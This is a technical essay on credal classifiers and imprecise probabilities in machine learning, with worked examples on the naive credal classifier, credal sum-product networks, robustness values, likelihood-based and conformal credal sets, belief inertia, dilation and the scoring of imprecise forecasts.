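The naive credal classifier is naive Bayes with a set of priors instead of one. *Learning Reliable Classifiers From Small or Incomplete Data Sets* (Corani and Zaffalon, 2008) describes how the classifier updates every prior by Bayes' rule to obtain a set of posteriors. One class dominates another if it is more probable under every posterior in the set. The classifier returns every class that no other class dominates.

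In a simple version, every estimated probability gets its own imprecise Dirichlet interval. The smoothing example had 20 training cases in each of the classes A and B, and a feature whose value "yes" occurred once in A and never in B. With s = 1, the probability of "yes" lies in [1/21, 2/21] for A and in [0, 1/21] for B. The probability of each class lies in [20/41, 21/41].

Suppose a new case has three such features, all with the value "yes". To check whether A dominates B, we give A its lowest probabilities and B its highest. The ratio of A to B is then

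(20/41)·(1/21)³ / [(21/41)·(1/21)³] = 20/21 ≈ 0.95.

Since this is below 1, at least one member of the set makes B more probable, so A does not dominate B. B does not dominate A either, because B's probability can be 0. The classifier therefore returns both classes, and the probability of A ranges from 0.49 to 1. Ordinary naive Bayes, with the one imaginary case split equally between "yes" and "no", gives A a probability of 0.964.

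With slightly more evidence, the classifier would return A alone. If each "yes" had occurred twice in A, for example, the lowest ratio would be 7.6. The classifier would also return A alone if "yes" had occurred in 100 of 1,000 cases of A and 50 of 1,000 cases of B, because the lowest ratio would then be 7.5.

The result near the boundary depends on details of the model. *Skeptical binary inferences in multi-label problems with sets of probabilities* (2022) uses intervals for the features but a single estimate for the class probabilities, because there are usually enough data to estimate those. In the example, this makes the lowest ratio exactly 1, so A still does not dominate.

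The original naive credal classifier links its intervals more tightly, and this does change the answer. It spreads one set of imaginary cases over all classes and features together. With s = 1, the worst possibility for A is a single imaginary case that belongs to B and has "yes" for all three features. That case raises B's total to 21 and leaves A's estimates at 1/20. The lowest ratio becomes (20/21)·(21/20)³, or about 1.10, so the classifier returns A alone. With s = 2, the ratio falls to 0.15 and it returns both.

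Separate intervals are easier to compute, but together they can make the range of class probabilities too wide. Suppose there are 30 features, and "yes" occurs in 10 of the 20 cases of each class for every feature, so that no feature favours either class. With s = 1, each feature still contributes a likelihood ratio between 10/11 and 11/10, and the product of all 30 ratios can be anywhere from 0.057 to 17. Even with the class probabilities fixed at one half, the probability of A can then be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.95. The width of such a set depends partly on the number of features, so widths are hard to compare between data sets.

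Missing values can also widen the set. Corani and Zaffalon extended the classifier to consider every way of filling in missing values when nobody knows why they are missing. Suppose that, of 1,000 patients, 450 have a symptom, 450 do not, and 100 have no record of it. With s = 1, the probability of the symptom lies between 450/1,001 and 551/1,001. This width of about 0.1 would hardly change with ten times as many patients and the same proportion of missing records. Corani and Zaffalon found that this widening can make the classifier too cautious, and they recommend using any knowledge of why values are missing.

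### From a set of distributions to a set of classes

Maximality is the rule that keeps every undominated class. A stricter rule, E-admissibility, keeps a class only if it is the most probable under at least one distribution in the set. A looser rule, interval dominance, drops a class only if its upper probability is below another class's lower probability. *Credal Model Averaging for classification* (2014) notes that interval dominance generally returns more classes than maximality, and that the two rules agree when there are only two classes.

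With three classes, all three rules can differ. The table shows two credal sets, each containing all mixtures of two distributions over classes A, B and C.

| The two distributions (A, B, C) | Interval dominance | Maximality | E-admissibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.60, 0.10, 0.30) and (0.10, 0.60, 0.30) | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B |
| (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) and (0.35, 0.25, 0.40) | A, B, C | A, C | A, C |

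In the first set, C is never the most probable class, since A or B always has a probability of at least 0.35. E-admissibility therefore excludes C. Maximality keeps it because C is more probable than A under one distribution and more probable than B under the other, so neither A nor B is more probable than C throughout the set. In the second set, A is always more probable than B, so maximality excludes B. Interval dominance keeps B because its highest probability, 0.40, exceeds A's lowest, 0.35, although these two values never occur in the same distribution.

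Maximality is usually easier to compute because it only compares pairs of classes. E-admissibility is easier to interpret because it collects the predictions of all the models in the set. *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* points out that the two criteria always agree on whether a single class remains. A class is the most probable under every model in the set exactly when it is more probable than each of its rivals under every model.

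*Updating with incomplete observations* (2014) treats an output of two classes as suspended judgement. A precise model can also suspend judgement, but for a different reason. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe methods that score a set of classes by its usefulness and return the set with the highest expected score. One common score gives 1 for a correct single class, 0.65 for a pair that contains the correct class, and 0 for any output that misses it. Under this score, a model with two classes to choose from returns both whenever neither has a probability above 0.65.

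In one group of patients, 510 of 1,000 recover, and in another, 2 of 3 do. If the precise model uses the raw frequencies, it returns both outcomes for the first group, where the probability of recovery is 0.51, and only recovery for the second, where it is 0.67. A credal classifier with s = 2 returns only recovery for the first group, because its interval is [0.509, 0.511], and both outcomes for the second, because its interval is [0.4, 0.8]. Getting warnings about both near-ties and small samples requires combining the two methods.

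A credal set can also yield a single, more cautious distribution. The Γ-maximin rule chooses the prediction whose worst expected loss, across all members of the set, is smallest. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) combines this rule with a measure that concentrates on the largest losses. In the special case of average log loss, the rule selects the member of the set with the highest entropy, which for two classes is the one closest to one half. Confidence therefore falls substantially only where the set is wide. For the sparse example, where the probability of A runs from 0.49 to 1, the output would be 0.5. For a group with 800 recoveries in 1,000 and an interval of [0.798, 0.800], it would be 0.798.

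### Perturbing learned parameters: credal sum-product networks

Another way to obtain a set of probabilities is to fit an ordinary model and then let its parameters vary. In *Credal Sum-Product Networks*, Mauá, Cozman and colleagues (2017) do this with the weights of a sum-product network to address the risk of overconfident classifications. Each sum node gets a set of possible weights. Every choice of weights from these sets defines an ordinary network, and the credal network is the set of all these networks.

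Their example has two yes-or-no variables, a and b. The top node is a weighted sum of three products, with weights 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The probability that a = 1 is 0.6 in the first two products and 0.1 in the third. Since b is not observed, the nodes for b all have the value 1. The overall probability that a = 1 is therefore 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45.

Mauá and colleagues then apply ε-contamination with ε = 0.1 to every sum node. This multiplies each weight by 0.9 and leaves a weight of 0.1 to distribute freely among the node's branches. The lowest probability of a = 1 comes from working upward from the bottom:

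1. The lowest values of the nodes for a are 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.
2. The three products then have the values 0.54, 0.54 and 0.09.
3. At the top, the free weight goes to the branch with the lowest value, so the weights are 0.18, 0.45 and 0.37. The total is 0.374.

For the highest probability, the nodes for a have values 0.64 and 0.19, the free weight goes to one of the best branches, and the total is 0.519. The single answer of 0.45 becomes the interval [0.374, 0.519]. More general sets of weights require solving a small linear program at each sum node, but the order of calculation is the same.

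Classification is harder because it compares two classes under the same weights. A weight that lowers the joint probability of one class may also lower that of the other, so the calculation has to minimise the difference between the two probabilities rather than compare the lowest value of one with the highest value of the other. If a node has two parents, minimising the difference may require a low value through one parent and a high value through the other. This conflict does not arise if every internal node has at most one parent, and Mauá and colleagues note that most learning algorithms produce networks of this form.

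| Query | Any network | At most one parent per internal node |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds on the probability of an observation | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Bounds on a conditional expectation | NP-hard | Polynomial time for a function of one variable |
| Whether one class dominates another | coNP-complete | Polynomial time with one class variable |

A similar calculation works for generative forests, which combine many decision trees into a single joint distribution. At each leaf, *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* computes the joint probability of the predicted class minus that of a rival class. At each branching point, it takes the smallest weighted average of the branches' values that the set of weights allows, and at the top node it averages over the trees. The prediction is safe if the result is positive for every rival. For example,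 if a branching point has equal weights and its branches have the values 0.02 and −0.01, the average is 0.005, and the smallest allowed average falls to 0 at ε = 1/3.

This method perturbs only the branch weights and keeps the probabilities inside each leaf fixed, even when a leaf contains very few training cases. A leaf with three training cases, all in class A, gives A a probability of 1 however large the perturbation is. The method therefore captures uncertainty about how often cases reach that leaf, but not about which class they belong to once there.

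### Sensitivity is different from sample size

With a fixed ε, the width of the interval does not depend on the sample size. If ε = 0.1, the hospital's estimate of 0.8 becomes the interval [0.72, 0.82] for both the patient with 10 matching cases and the patient with 1,000. The interval measures sensitivity, or how much the answer changes when the parameters move by a given amount, but not how far the parameters can move and still be consistent with the data.

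The imprecise Dirichlet model is also a form of ε-contamination, with an ε that depends on the number of cases, N. If n of the N cases belong to a class, contaminating the observed frequency n/N by ε gives a lower bound of (1 − ε)·n/N and an upper bound of (1 − ε)·n/N + ε. Setting ε = s/(N + s) turns these into n/(N + s) and (n + s)/(N + s), the ends of the imprecise Dirichlet interval. Whether the set registers sparse data therefore depends on whether ε shrinks as N grows.

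The difference is large in a deep network. With s = 1, this formula gives ε = 0.2 at a node that 4 training cases reach, and about 0.000001 at a node that a million reach. A fixed ε of 0.01 is 20 times too small at the first node and 10,000 times too large at the second. Conaty et al. and Mauá et al. both use one ε for the whole network, but a credal sum-product network could use the formula at every node, since the learning algorithm already counts the cases there.

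In *Learning Credal Sum-Product Networks*, Levray and Belle (2019) learn the sets of weights from data, but their sets register missing values. Their algorithm sorts the rows of a table into clusters and may put a row with missing values into several clusters, which leaves the share of rows in each cluster uncertain. Complete rows do not create this uncertainty, so on a table with no missing values the sets should shrink to single weights, however few rows there are.

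### Robustness values

Instead of choosing ε, one can calculate how large it can become before the prediction changes. The robustness value of a prediction is the smallest perturbation at which the predicted class is no longer the uniquely most probable class under some member of the set. Detavernier and De Bock see this as an advantage because estimating how wrong a model is can be very difficult, whereas the robustness value can be computed from the model alone. They describe it as the amount of uncertainty a prediction could withstand, regardless of how much is present.

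For ε-contamination of the whole joint distribution, which they call global, the value has a simple formula. Let p₁ be the joint probability of the predicted class and the input's features, and p₂ that of the runner-up. Contamination multiplies both by 1 − ε and leaves a probability of ε to place anywhere. The most damaging choice is to give all of it to the runner-up with exactly these features. The prediction ceases to be the unique winner when

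(1 − ε)·p₁ = (1 − ε)·p₂ + ε.

If g = p₁ − p₂ is the gap between the two joint probabilities, this becomes (1 − ε)·g = ε, so the robustness value is

ε = g / (1 + g).

The value cannot exceed one half, and it always rises with the gap g, which is the probability of the input's features, p(f), multiplied by the difference between the two class probabilities. The value therefore depends on how probable the features are, which is information that a generative classifier discards when it divides by p(f). A rare input can get a low value even if the classifier is very confident.

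| Probability of the input | Class probabilities | Gap g | Global robustness value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.074 |
| 0.2 | 0.502 and 0.498 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |

The first prediction ranks highest by class probability. Its robustness value, however, is far below that of the second and about level with that of the third, which is a near-tie between classes on a common input. A reader therefore cannot tell from a low robustness value alone whether the input is rare or the classes are close.

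Rarity is also not the same as a lack of data. An input with probability 0.001 has about one matching case in a training set of 1,000, but about 1,000 in a training set of a million. Its robustness value is 0.0009 in both. To take account of sample size, one can compare the value with the ε of the imprecise Dirichlet model. The prediction survives if g/(1 + g) is greater than s/(N + s), which simplifies to

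N·g > s.

If the joint probabilities are observed frequencies, N·g is the number of matching cases by which the predicted class leads. For the rare input, this lead is 0.9 with 1,000 training cases and 900 with a million. With s = 1, the prediction fails the test in the smaller data set and passes in the larger one. Within a single data set N is constant, so the robustness value ranks predictions in the same order as this test. The rankings can differ only when predictions from data sets of different sizes are compared.

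### Local robustness of naive Bayes

Naive Bayes also allows a local perturbation, which contaminates the class probabilities and each feature's probabilities separately. The worst case multiplies every factor of the predicted class by 1 − ε and turns each factor q of a rival into (1 − ε)·q + ε. Dividing both sides by the powers of 1 − ε gives the condition that Detavernier and De Bock prove. The local robustness value is the ε at which

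p(ĉ)·∏ p(fᵢ | ĉ) = max over c of (p(c) + r)·∏ (p(fᵢ | c) + r), where r = ε / (1 − ε).

Here ĉ is the predicted class, c ranges over the other classes, and the products are over the features. The right-hand side increases with ε, so bisection can find the solution.

In the sparse example with three features, smoothing affects the local robustness value much less than the probability. As the smoothing constant falls from 1 to 0.01, the probability of A rises from 0.889 to 0.999999, while the local robustness value rises only from 0.041 to 0.046. The probability is extreme because B's estimates are tiny, and a small contamination is enough to replace them.

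But the local value does not register sample size either, as a comparison with the larger data set shows. Both rows use unsmoothed observed frequencies and equal class probabilities.

| "Yes" in A and in B | Probability of A | Local robustness value | ε for the features with s = 1 | Classes returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 20 and 0 of 20 | 1 | 0.046 | 0.048 | A and B |
| 100 of 1,000 and 50 of 1,000 | 0.889 | 0.045 | 0.001 | A |

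The two predictions are almost equally robust, although one depends on three isolated cases and the other on hundreds. The imprecise Dirichlet model distinguishes them because its ε is nearly 50 times smaller for the larger data set. A robustness value is still useful for finding errors if fragile predictions are often wrong, which experiments can test.

The shape of the perturbation also matters for rare values. Contamination by ε can raise a probability of 0 to as much as ε, as can a set of all distributions within a total variation distance of ε. *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* uses a set based on chi-squared divergence, in which a perturbation of size δ moves a probability q by at most √(δ·q·(1 − q)). This bound has the same form as the standard error of a frequency, so δ = 1/N would correspond to one standard error for a sample of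 N. But it leaves a probability of 0 at 0, so a model without smoothing would still assign probability 0 to any value that never occurs in the training data for a class.

### Keeping every model that fits well enough

The third construction starts from the likelihood, which is the probability that a model gives to the training labels. The relative likelihood of a model is its likelihood divided by that of the best-fitting model. *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (Löhr, Hofman and colleagues, 2025) treats a model as plausible if this ratio is at least some cutoff between 0 and 1. The credal set for an input contains the predictions of all the plausible models.

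They illustrate the cutoff with ten tosses of a fair coin, for which the best estimate is 0.6. The true probability, 0.5, has a relative likelihood of 0.82, so a cutoff of 0.9 excludes it and a cutoff of 0.8 includes it. Lowering the cutoff makes the set more likely to contain the truth but also less informative. With one unknown probability and a large sample, a cutoff of about 0.15 gives the usual 95% confidence interval.

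The next table compares these sets with the imprecise Dirichlet interval for the hospital's patients.

| Recovered | Imprecise Dirichlet, s = 2 | Cutoff 0.9 | Cutoff 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No matching cases | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| 4 of 4 | [0.667, 1] | [0.974, 1] | [0.622, 1] |
| 8 of 10 | [0.667, 0.833] | [0.738, 0.854] | [0.503, 0.963] |
| 800 of 1,000 | [0.798, 0.800] | [0.794, 0.806] | [0.775, 0.824] |

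All three intervals widen as data become sparse, but at different rates. The imprecise Dirichlet interval shrinks in proportion to 1/N, while the other two shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√N, as sampling error does. With 1,000 patients, the imprecise Dirichlet interval is about 25 times narrower than the one with the cutoff of 0.15. The imprecise Dirichlet interval measures how much the estimate depends on the prior, and the true recovery rate may easily lie outside it.

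A high cutoff, however, excludes too many probabilities when a small sample is unanimous. After four recoveries out of four, a cutoff of 0.9 excludes every recovery rate below 0.974. Small samples that are unanimous by chance are a major source of overconfidence, and relative likelihood protects against them only if the cutoff is low enough.

Nobody can search through all the plausible neural networks, so Löhr and colleagues approximate the set by training several networks and stopping each one early, when its relative likelihood reaches a target between the cutoff and 1. They start each network with a strong bias toward one class and spread these biases over the classes. The predictions therefore cover the whole range of probabilities before training, and the set of predictions shrinks as the networks learn.

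A method that needs less computation may not register sparse data at all. In *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*, Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026) use a single trained network and add the same constant to its score for one class on every input. They find the largest and smallest constants that keep the relative likelihood on the training data above the cutoff. These two constants give the upper and lower probability of that class for any new input.

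Since the constants are the same for all inputs, the width depends only on the probability the network gives. Suppose the constants are 0.5 and −0.5. A probability of 0.5 becomes the interval [0.378, 0.622], with a width of 0.245, while a probability of 0.99 becomes [0.984, 0.994], with a width of 0.010. If a ReLU network gives a probability close to 0 or 1 for an input far from its training data, the interval for that input will be very narrow. More training data would narrow the intervals everywhere, including in regions that contain none of the new data.

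In their 2026 paper on risk-averse decisions, Löhr and colleagues instead measure likelihood near the input. They compare the network's internal features for the new input with those for each training example, and give each example a weight between 0 and 1 according to similarity. The sum of the weights is the evidence, e. The weighted class frequencies form a local estimate p̂, and the credal set contains every distribution p with

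KL(p̂ ‖ p) ≤ log(1/cutoff) / e,

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far p is from p̂. The less evidence there is, the larger the set. With a local estimate of 0.8 and a cutoff of 0.5, the interval is about [0.785, 0.815] when the evidence is 1,000, [0.63, 0.92] when it is 10, and almost [0, 1] when it is 0.1.

Of the three methods for neural networks, this one connects the width of the set most directly to nearby data. However, it relies on the network giving unfamiliar inputs unfamiliar internal features. If the network gives a strange image almost the same features as thousands of training images, the evidence will be high and the set will be narrow.

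### The spread of an ensemble

The fourth construction trains several models and uses the range of their probabilities, or all mixtures of their distributions, as the credal set. The models differ because they start from different random weights or train on different resamples of the data. They should learn similar probabilities where there are many examples but may disagree elsewhere.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe a common measure of this disagreement based on entropy, the usual measure of a distribution's uncertainty, which ranges from 0 to 1 bit for two classes. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the members' average prediction, aleatoric uncertainty is the average of the members' entropies, and epistemic uncertainty is the total minus the aleatoric part. If two members both give class A a probability of 0.5, the total is 1 bit and none of it is epistemic. If one gives 0.9 and the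 other 0.1, the total is still 1 bit, but 0.53 bits of it are epistemic.

Resampling misses some possibilities that a small data set does not rule out. In the sparse example, "yes" never occurs in class B, so it never occurs there in any resample. Some resamples will omit the cases of A with "yes" and make the model less confident, but no member will favour B, except through small differences in class size. A wider set of priors would allow for B being more probable. With separate intervals and s = 2, for instance, the probability of A could be as low as 0.10.

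The spread also depends on how many models there are and how they are trained. Adding a model can widen the range but never narrow it, so ten models tend to give wider intervals than five on the same data. Löhr and colleagues, in their paper on relative likelihood, argue that the models in an ordinary ensemble cluster around the best-fitting one. Their spread then understates the range of models that the data allow.

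Far from the training data, each member of an ensemble of ReLU networks assigns a probability near 1 to some class. If the members favor different classes, the width approaches 1, and if they all favor the same one, it approaches 0. If five members picked between two classes independently and at random, all five would agree one time in sixteen. Real members share training data and architecture, so they are likely to agree more often, and they can all be wrong when they do.

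## Theoretical limits of set-valued probabilities

Every construction described so far depends on a number that the data do not supply, such as the strength s, the size of ε, a likelihood cutoff or the number of models in an ensemble. A set that starts from complete ignorance never narrows, however much data it is given, so some such choice is needed, though relying on the data alone would be more satisfying.

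### Learning from ignorance

Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias N times and sees n heads. Under a prior equivalent to s imaginary tosses, a fraction t of them heads, the probability of heads on the next toss is (n + s·t)/(N + s). As s grows, this approaches t whatever the data. If the set of priors includes every s above 0 and every t between 0 and 1, the probabilities therefore still fill the whole interval (0, 1) after any number of tosses. The data change the probability under each prior, but the set always includes priors with s so large that the change is tiny. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, for example, a prior with s = 1,000,000 and t = 0.01 gives 0.0105, and one with the same s and t = 0.99 gives 0.9895.

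Philosophers call it belief inertia when evidence fails to narrow a set of probabilities. In a version from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, evidence multiplies the odds between two rival hypotheses by some factor, so if the prior odds can be anything from 0 to infinity, the posterior odds can be too. For example, evidence that favours one hypothesis by 99 to 1 still leaves it with a probability of only 0.01 if its prior probability was about 0.0001.

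Walley accepted this result. He regarded total ignorance as a trivial state from which nobody should expect to learn much, and pointed out that priors close to it can still lead to reasonable conclusions. In his own model with s fixed, for example, the interval starts at [0, 1] but narrows as the tosses come in.

The model can learn because its priors already constrain some predictions. Every prior with s = 2 gives a probability of at least 2/3 that the first two tosses match, and every prior with s = 1 gives at least 3/4. Near-certainty that the coin is fair would put this probability at about one half, so fixing s excludes that belief before the first toss, when no evidence justifies excluding it.

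Belief inertia matters to those who adopt sets of probabilities because they think beliefs should reflect only the evidence. Vallinder (2018) makes the objection in a general form in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes the resulting dilemma. If the set includes everything compatible with the evidence, learning may be impossible, but the ways of avoiding inertia seem to rely on something other than evidence.

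One solution is to discard priors that predicted the data very badly, an idea the encyclopedia traces to Wilson and Cattaneo. In the coin example, the prior with s = 1,000,000 and t = 0.01 makes the observed tosses less than 10⁻⁶⁰⁰ times as probable as a fair coin does, so any sensible cutoff removes it. Relative likelihood applies the same idea to fitted models. This approach allows learning to resume, but someone has to choose the cutoff.

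No single value of s suits every sample size. Suppose the true recovery rate is 0.8 and we want the interval to contain it in at least 95% of samples. This requires s = 10 with 10 patients and s of about 105 with 1,000 patients. With 1,000 patients and s = 2, the interval would contain the true rate in only about 6% of samples. The required s grows roughly with the square root of the sample size N, so the intervals from a fixed s are not confidence intervals.

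The best defence of a fixed s is that precise models must fix s too, as well as t. Seamus Bradley makes a similar but broader argument that some imprecise probabilities do better overall than precise ones, judged by whether they are coherent, allow learning and ignore irrelevant differences in how a problem is presented.

The choice could also depend on how much caution the decision maker prefers. *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier* (2026) proposes a practical procedure for finding this out. The procedure values a set of predicted classes by its size and works with any method of producing such sets. It can determine how often a classifier should return several classes, but not for which inputs it should do so.

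### Dilation

More evidence can also make an interval wider. Let H be the event that a fair coin lands heads, and let X be an independent event with an unknown probability x. Suppose we learn Y, that H and X agree: either both are true or both are false. Whatever x is, the probability of agreement is

P(Y) = ½·x + ½·(1 − x) = ½.

The probability that H is true and agrees with X is ½·x, so

P(H given Y) = (½·x) / ½ = x.

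Since x can be anything from 0 to 1, the probability of H widens from exactly one half to the whole interval [0, 1]. If we learn instead that H and X disagree, the probability becomes 1 − x, which also covers [0, 1]. The interval widens whichever answer we get, an effect called dilation.

The philosopher Roger White turned this into a puzzle. Someone writes whichever of "X" and "not X" is true on the heads side of a fair coin and the false one on the tails side, then paints over the heads and tails markings so that you cannot tell which side is which. The coin lands with "X" facing up. If you know nothing about X, you seem to learn nothing about whether the coin landed heads, so it is odd that your belief that it did should change from one half to complete uncertainty. It is odder still that you could have predicted this change before the toss.

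Dilation happens routinely in models based on counts. Suppose 500 of 1,000 patients recovered, and the hospital also records whether each patient arrived on an odd or an even date. If the date is irrelevant, each group might have 250 recoveries among 500 patients. With s = 2, the interval for a new patient is [0.499, 0.501] before we look at the date and [0.498, 0.502] afterwards, whether it is odd or even. Conditioning on seven irrelevant yes-or-no features would leave about 8 matching patients and widen the interval to about 0.2.

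A wide interval may therefore mean that the description contains too many features rather than that the patient is unusual. A narrow interval can also arise from little or no data. In the coin example, the initial probability of exactly one half comes from the coin's symmetry and requires no tosses.

Defenders reply that agreement with X is evidence about H unless x is exactly one half. Someone who is 99% sure of X should become 99% sure of heads on seeing "X" face up. People with different opinions about X will reasonably end up with different opinions about H, and the set includes all of these opinions. Each person also satisfies the usual requirement that present belief should equal the average of expected future beliefs, because ½·x + ½·(1 − x) = ½.

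Another part of the defence is that the interval for H does not describe the whole set. Learning that H and X agree leads to a different set from learning that they disagree, although both give H the interval [0, 1]. The original set was not fully precise either, since the probability that H is true and agrees with X could be anything from 0 to one half. This answers the charge of irrationality, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to use the interval's width as a warning, because the width alone omits the information on which the defence relies.

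The encyclopedia also reports attempts to explain the strangeness away. Hart and Titelbaum attribute it to learning "H if and only if X", which is unintuitive even with precise probabilities, and Gong and Meng attribute it to misspecified statistical inference. The hospital example fits Gong and Meng's explanation, since a model that recognised the date as irrelevant would pool the two groups. Eva and Stern show in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that similar losses of opinion occur in a much broader class of theories, so abandoning sets of probabilities would not necessarily avoid them.

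The statistician I. J. Good showed that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision made with precise probabilities, but it can do so with set-valued ones. Suppose a bet on H wins £3 or loses £2, and its expected gain is £0.50 before we learn anything about X. After we learn X, the lowest expected gain in the set is −£2 whatever the value of X, so a person who goes by the worst case will refuse the bet. They would therefore pay to avoid learning X. Bradley and Steele argue that Good's result partly holds for sets, but a credal classifier combined with a worst-case rule can still become less useful when it gets an extra feature.

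### Scoring imprecise forecasts

For precise forecasts, a proper scoring rule makes honesty the best policy. The Brier score, for example, gives a forecast q a penalty of (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it does not. For a forecaster who believes that the probability is p, the expected penalty is

p·(1 − q)² + (1 − p)·q² = (q − p)² + p·(1 − p),

which is smallest when q = p. A forecaster who believes 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24 for reporting 0.6 and 0.33 for reporting 0.9. The score is strictly proper because no other report does as well. The same property makes such scores useful for training and comparing models, since the true probabilities have the best expected score.

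*Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2011) shows why intervals are harder to score than precise probabilities. A natural rule applies a squared-error penalty to the more favourable end of the interval, which is the upper probability if the event happens and the lower probability if it does not. But under this rule [0, 1] always gets a penalty of 0. If we add the interval's width to the penalty, [0.25, 0.75] gets 9/16 and a precise forecast of 0.5 gets 1/4, whether or not the event happens. A forecaster who honestly holds the interval should therefore report 0.5 instead.

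Adjusting the penalty does not help. If it is c times the width, with c below one half, an interval of width w centred on 0.5 gets

(1 − w)²/4 + c·w

whatever happens, and this is smallest at w = 1 − 2c. With c = 1/4, everyone does better by reporting [0.25, 0.75] than any other interval centred on 0.5, whether they hold [0.4, 0.6] or [0, 1], or are certain that the coin is fair. The rule rewards a width that we chose in advance, not the forecaster's own.

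Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that no continuous, real-valued score for intervals is strictly proper. They assume that a forecaster whose interval is a single probability maximises expected utility, and that no forecaster chooses a report that does worse than another whatever happens. Each report can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its penalties if the event happens and if it does not. The points for precise forecasts form an unbroken curve. If the point for an interval lies on or above this curve, some precise forecast does at least as well in both cases, so there is no reason to report the interval. If it lies below the curve, the interval does better than some precise forecast in both cases, so a person who holds that precise probability has a reason to report the interval instead.

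The philosopher James Joyce holds that rational beliefs are those that do well on accuracy, and also that beliefs should often be imprecise. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of the theorem to argue that nobody can consistently hold both views.

Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) show in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* that only constant scores are proper under a stronger definition, which requires an honest report to do at least as well as any other according to every probability in the forecaster's set. The set [0, 1] contains both 0 and 1, so a forecaster who holds it must score at least as well by reporting [0, 1] as by reporting anything else, whether or not the event happens. But a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.6 must expect a report of 0.6 to score at least as well as [0, 1], which is possible only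 if the two reports always score the same. The same reasoning applies to every set that contains a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

Each way around these theorems drops one of their conditions. Seidenfeld and colleagues use two scores, one for each end of the interval, and consult the second only to break ties in the first. This pair is strictly proper for forecasters who judge reports by their worst expected score. But it ranks forecasts without giving each one a single number, which we need to average over test cases or train a network by gradient descent.

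Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, keep an ordinary strictly proper score and ask the forecaster for every forecast they consider acceptable. Which forecasts are acceptable depends on the decision rule. Suppose the forecaster's set contains only 0.2 and 0.4. E-admissibility, which accepts a forecast if it is best under some probability in the set, gives exactly 0.2 and 0.4. Maximality gives the whole interval [0.2, 0.4], and Γ-maximin with the Brier score gives only 0.4, the point nearest one half. The method works if the forecaster cooperates, but the score does not reward them for listing every acceptable forecast.

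Singh and colleagues include the person who will use the forecast in their analysis. If this user acts on the midpoint of the reported interval and pays the forecaster according to the result, no report earns more than an honest one, but [0.6, 0.8] earns the same as [0.5, 0.9] because both have a midpoint of 0.7. The solution is for the user to choose at random, after seeing the report, how much weight to give each end. If every weighting is possible and each precise probability has its own best action, only reporting the true set maximises the forecaster's expected payment. The forecaster must also accept the user's weighting when judging their own expected payment.

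Such a rule can be used to elicit the set a forecaster already holds, but not to train a model to choose how wide its set should be. Suppose the true recovery rate is 0.8 and we score reports by the Brier score at a uniformly random point of the interval. The expected penalty for the interval [0.6, 1] is 0.013 higher than for a precise forecast of 0.8, about the same excess as for a precise forecast that is off by 0.115. An interval can therefore score better than a bad precise forecast but never better than a perfect one, and training on this score would favour sets that shrink to a point.

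The choice of score also depends on where the data come from. In *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, Fröhlich and Williamson (2024) study data whose probabilities change from case to case, and judge a forecast by the worst expected loss of a person who acts on it. They show that the forecast with the best score may not be calibrated, although the two goals agree for precise forecasts. For example, if the chance of rain varies between 0.2 and 0.4 from day to day, the single forecast with the smallest worst-case Brier penalty is 0.4, but over a long period it will rain on fewer than 40% of days.

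Calibration is easy to satisfy with interval forecasts. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) calls such forecasts calibrated if the number of events that occur lies between the sum of the lower probabilities and the sum of the upper ones. If 100 patients all get [0.6, 0.8], between 60 and 80 of them must recover. A model that always gives [0, 1] is therefore always calibrated. Errors can also cancel, as they do in average calibration. Suppose 50 patients get [0, 0.1] and all recover, while another 50 get [0.9, 1] and all die. The sums are 45 and 55, and 50 patients recover, so the forecasts are calibrated even though they are badly wrong for every patient.

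### Conformal credal sets

Since a score cannot tell a model how wide its set should be, one might set the width by how often the set contains the truth. Conformal methods do this with a separate collection of calibration data. Huang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Calibration via Conformalized Credal Inference*, use a particularly simple construction:

1. Set aside n inputs that played no part in training and obtain a reference distribution over the labels for each.
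2. Run the model on these inputs and measure the distance between its distribution and the reference one.
3. Sort the distances and take the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)·(1 − α) rounded up and α is the tolerated failure rate.
4. For a new input, include every distribution within this distance of the model's output.

With 99 calibration inputs and α = 0.1, the limit is the 90th smallest distance. If distance is the difference in probability and the limit is 0.15, a prediction of 0.8 becomes the interval [0.65, 0.95].

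The guarantee requires the calibration inputs and the new input to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new distance is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration distance at least 90% of the time. This is true however bad the model is. *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (2024) notes that the guarantee holds for any way of measuring the mismatch, but that a better measure usually gives smaller sets. A poor model's errors make the sets larger, and Huang (2026) warns in *Foundations of Reliable Inference* that the resulting sets tend to be uninformative.

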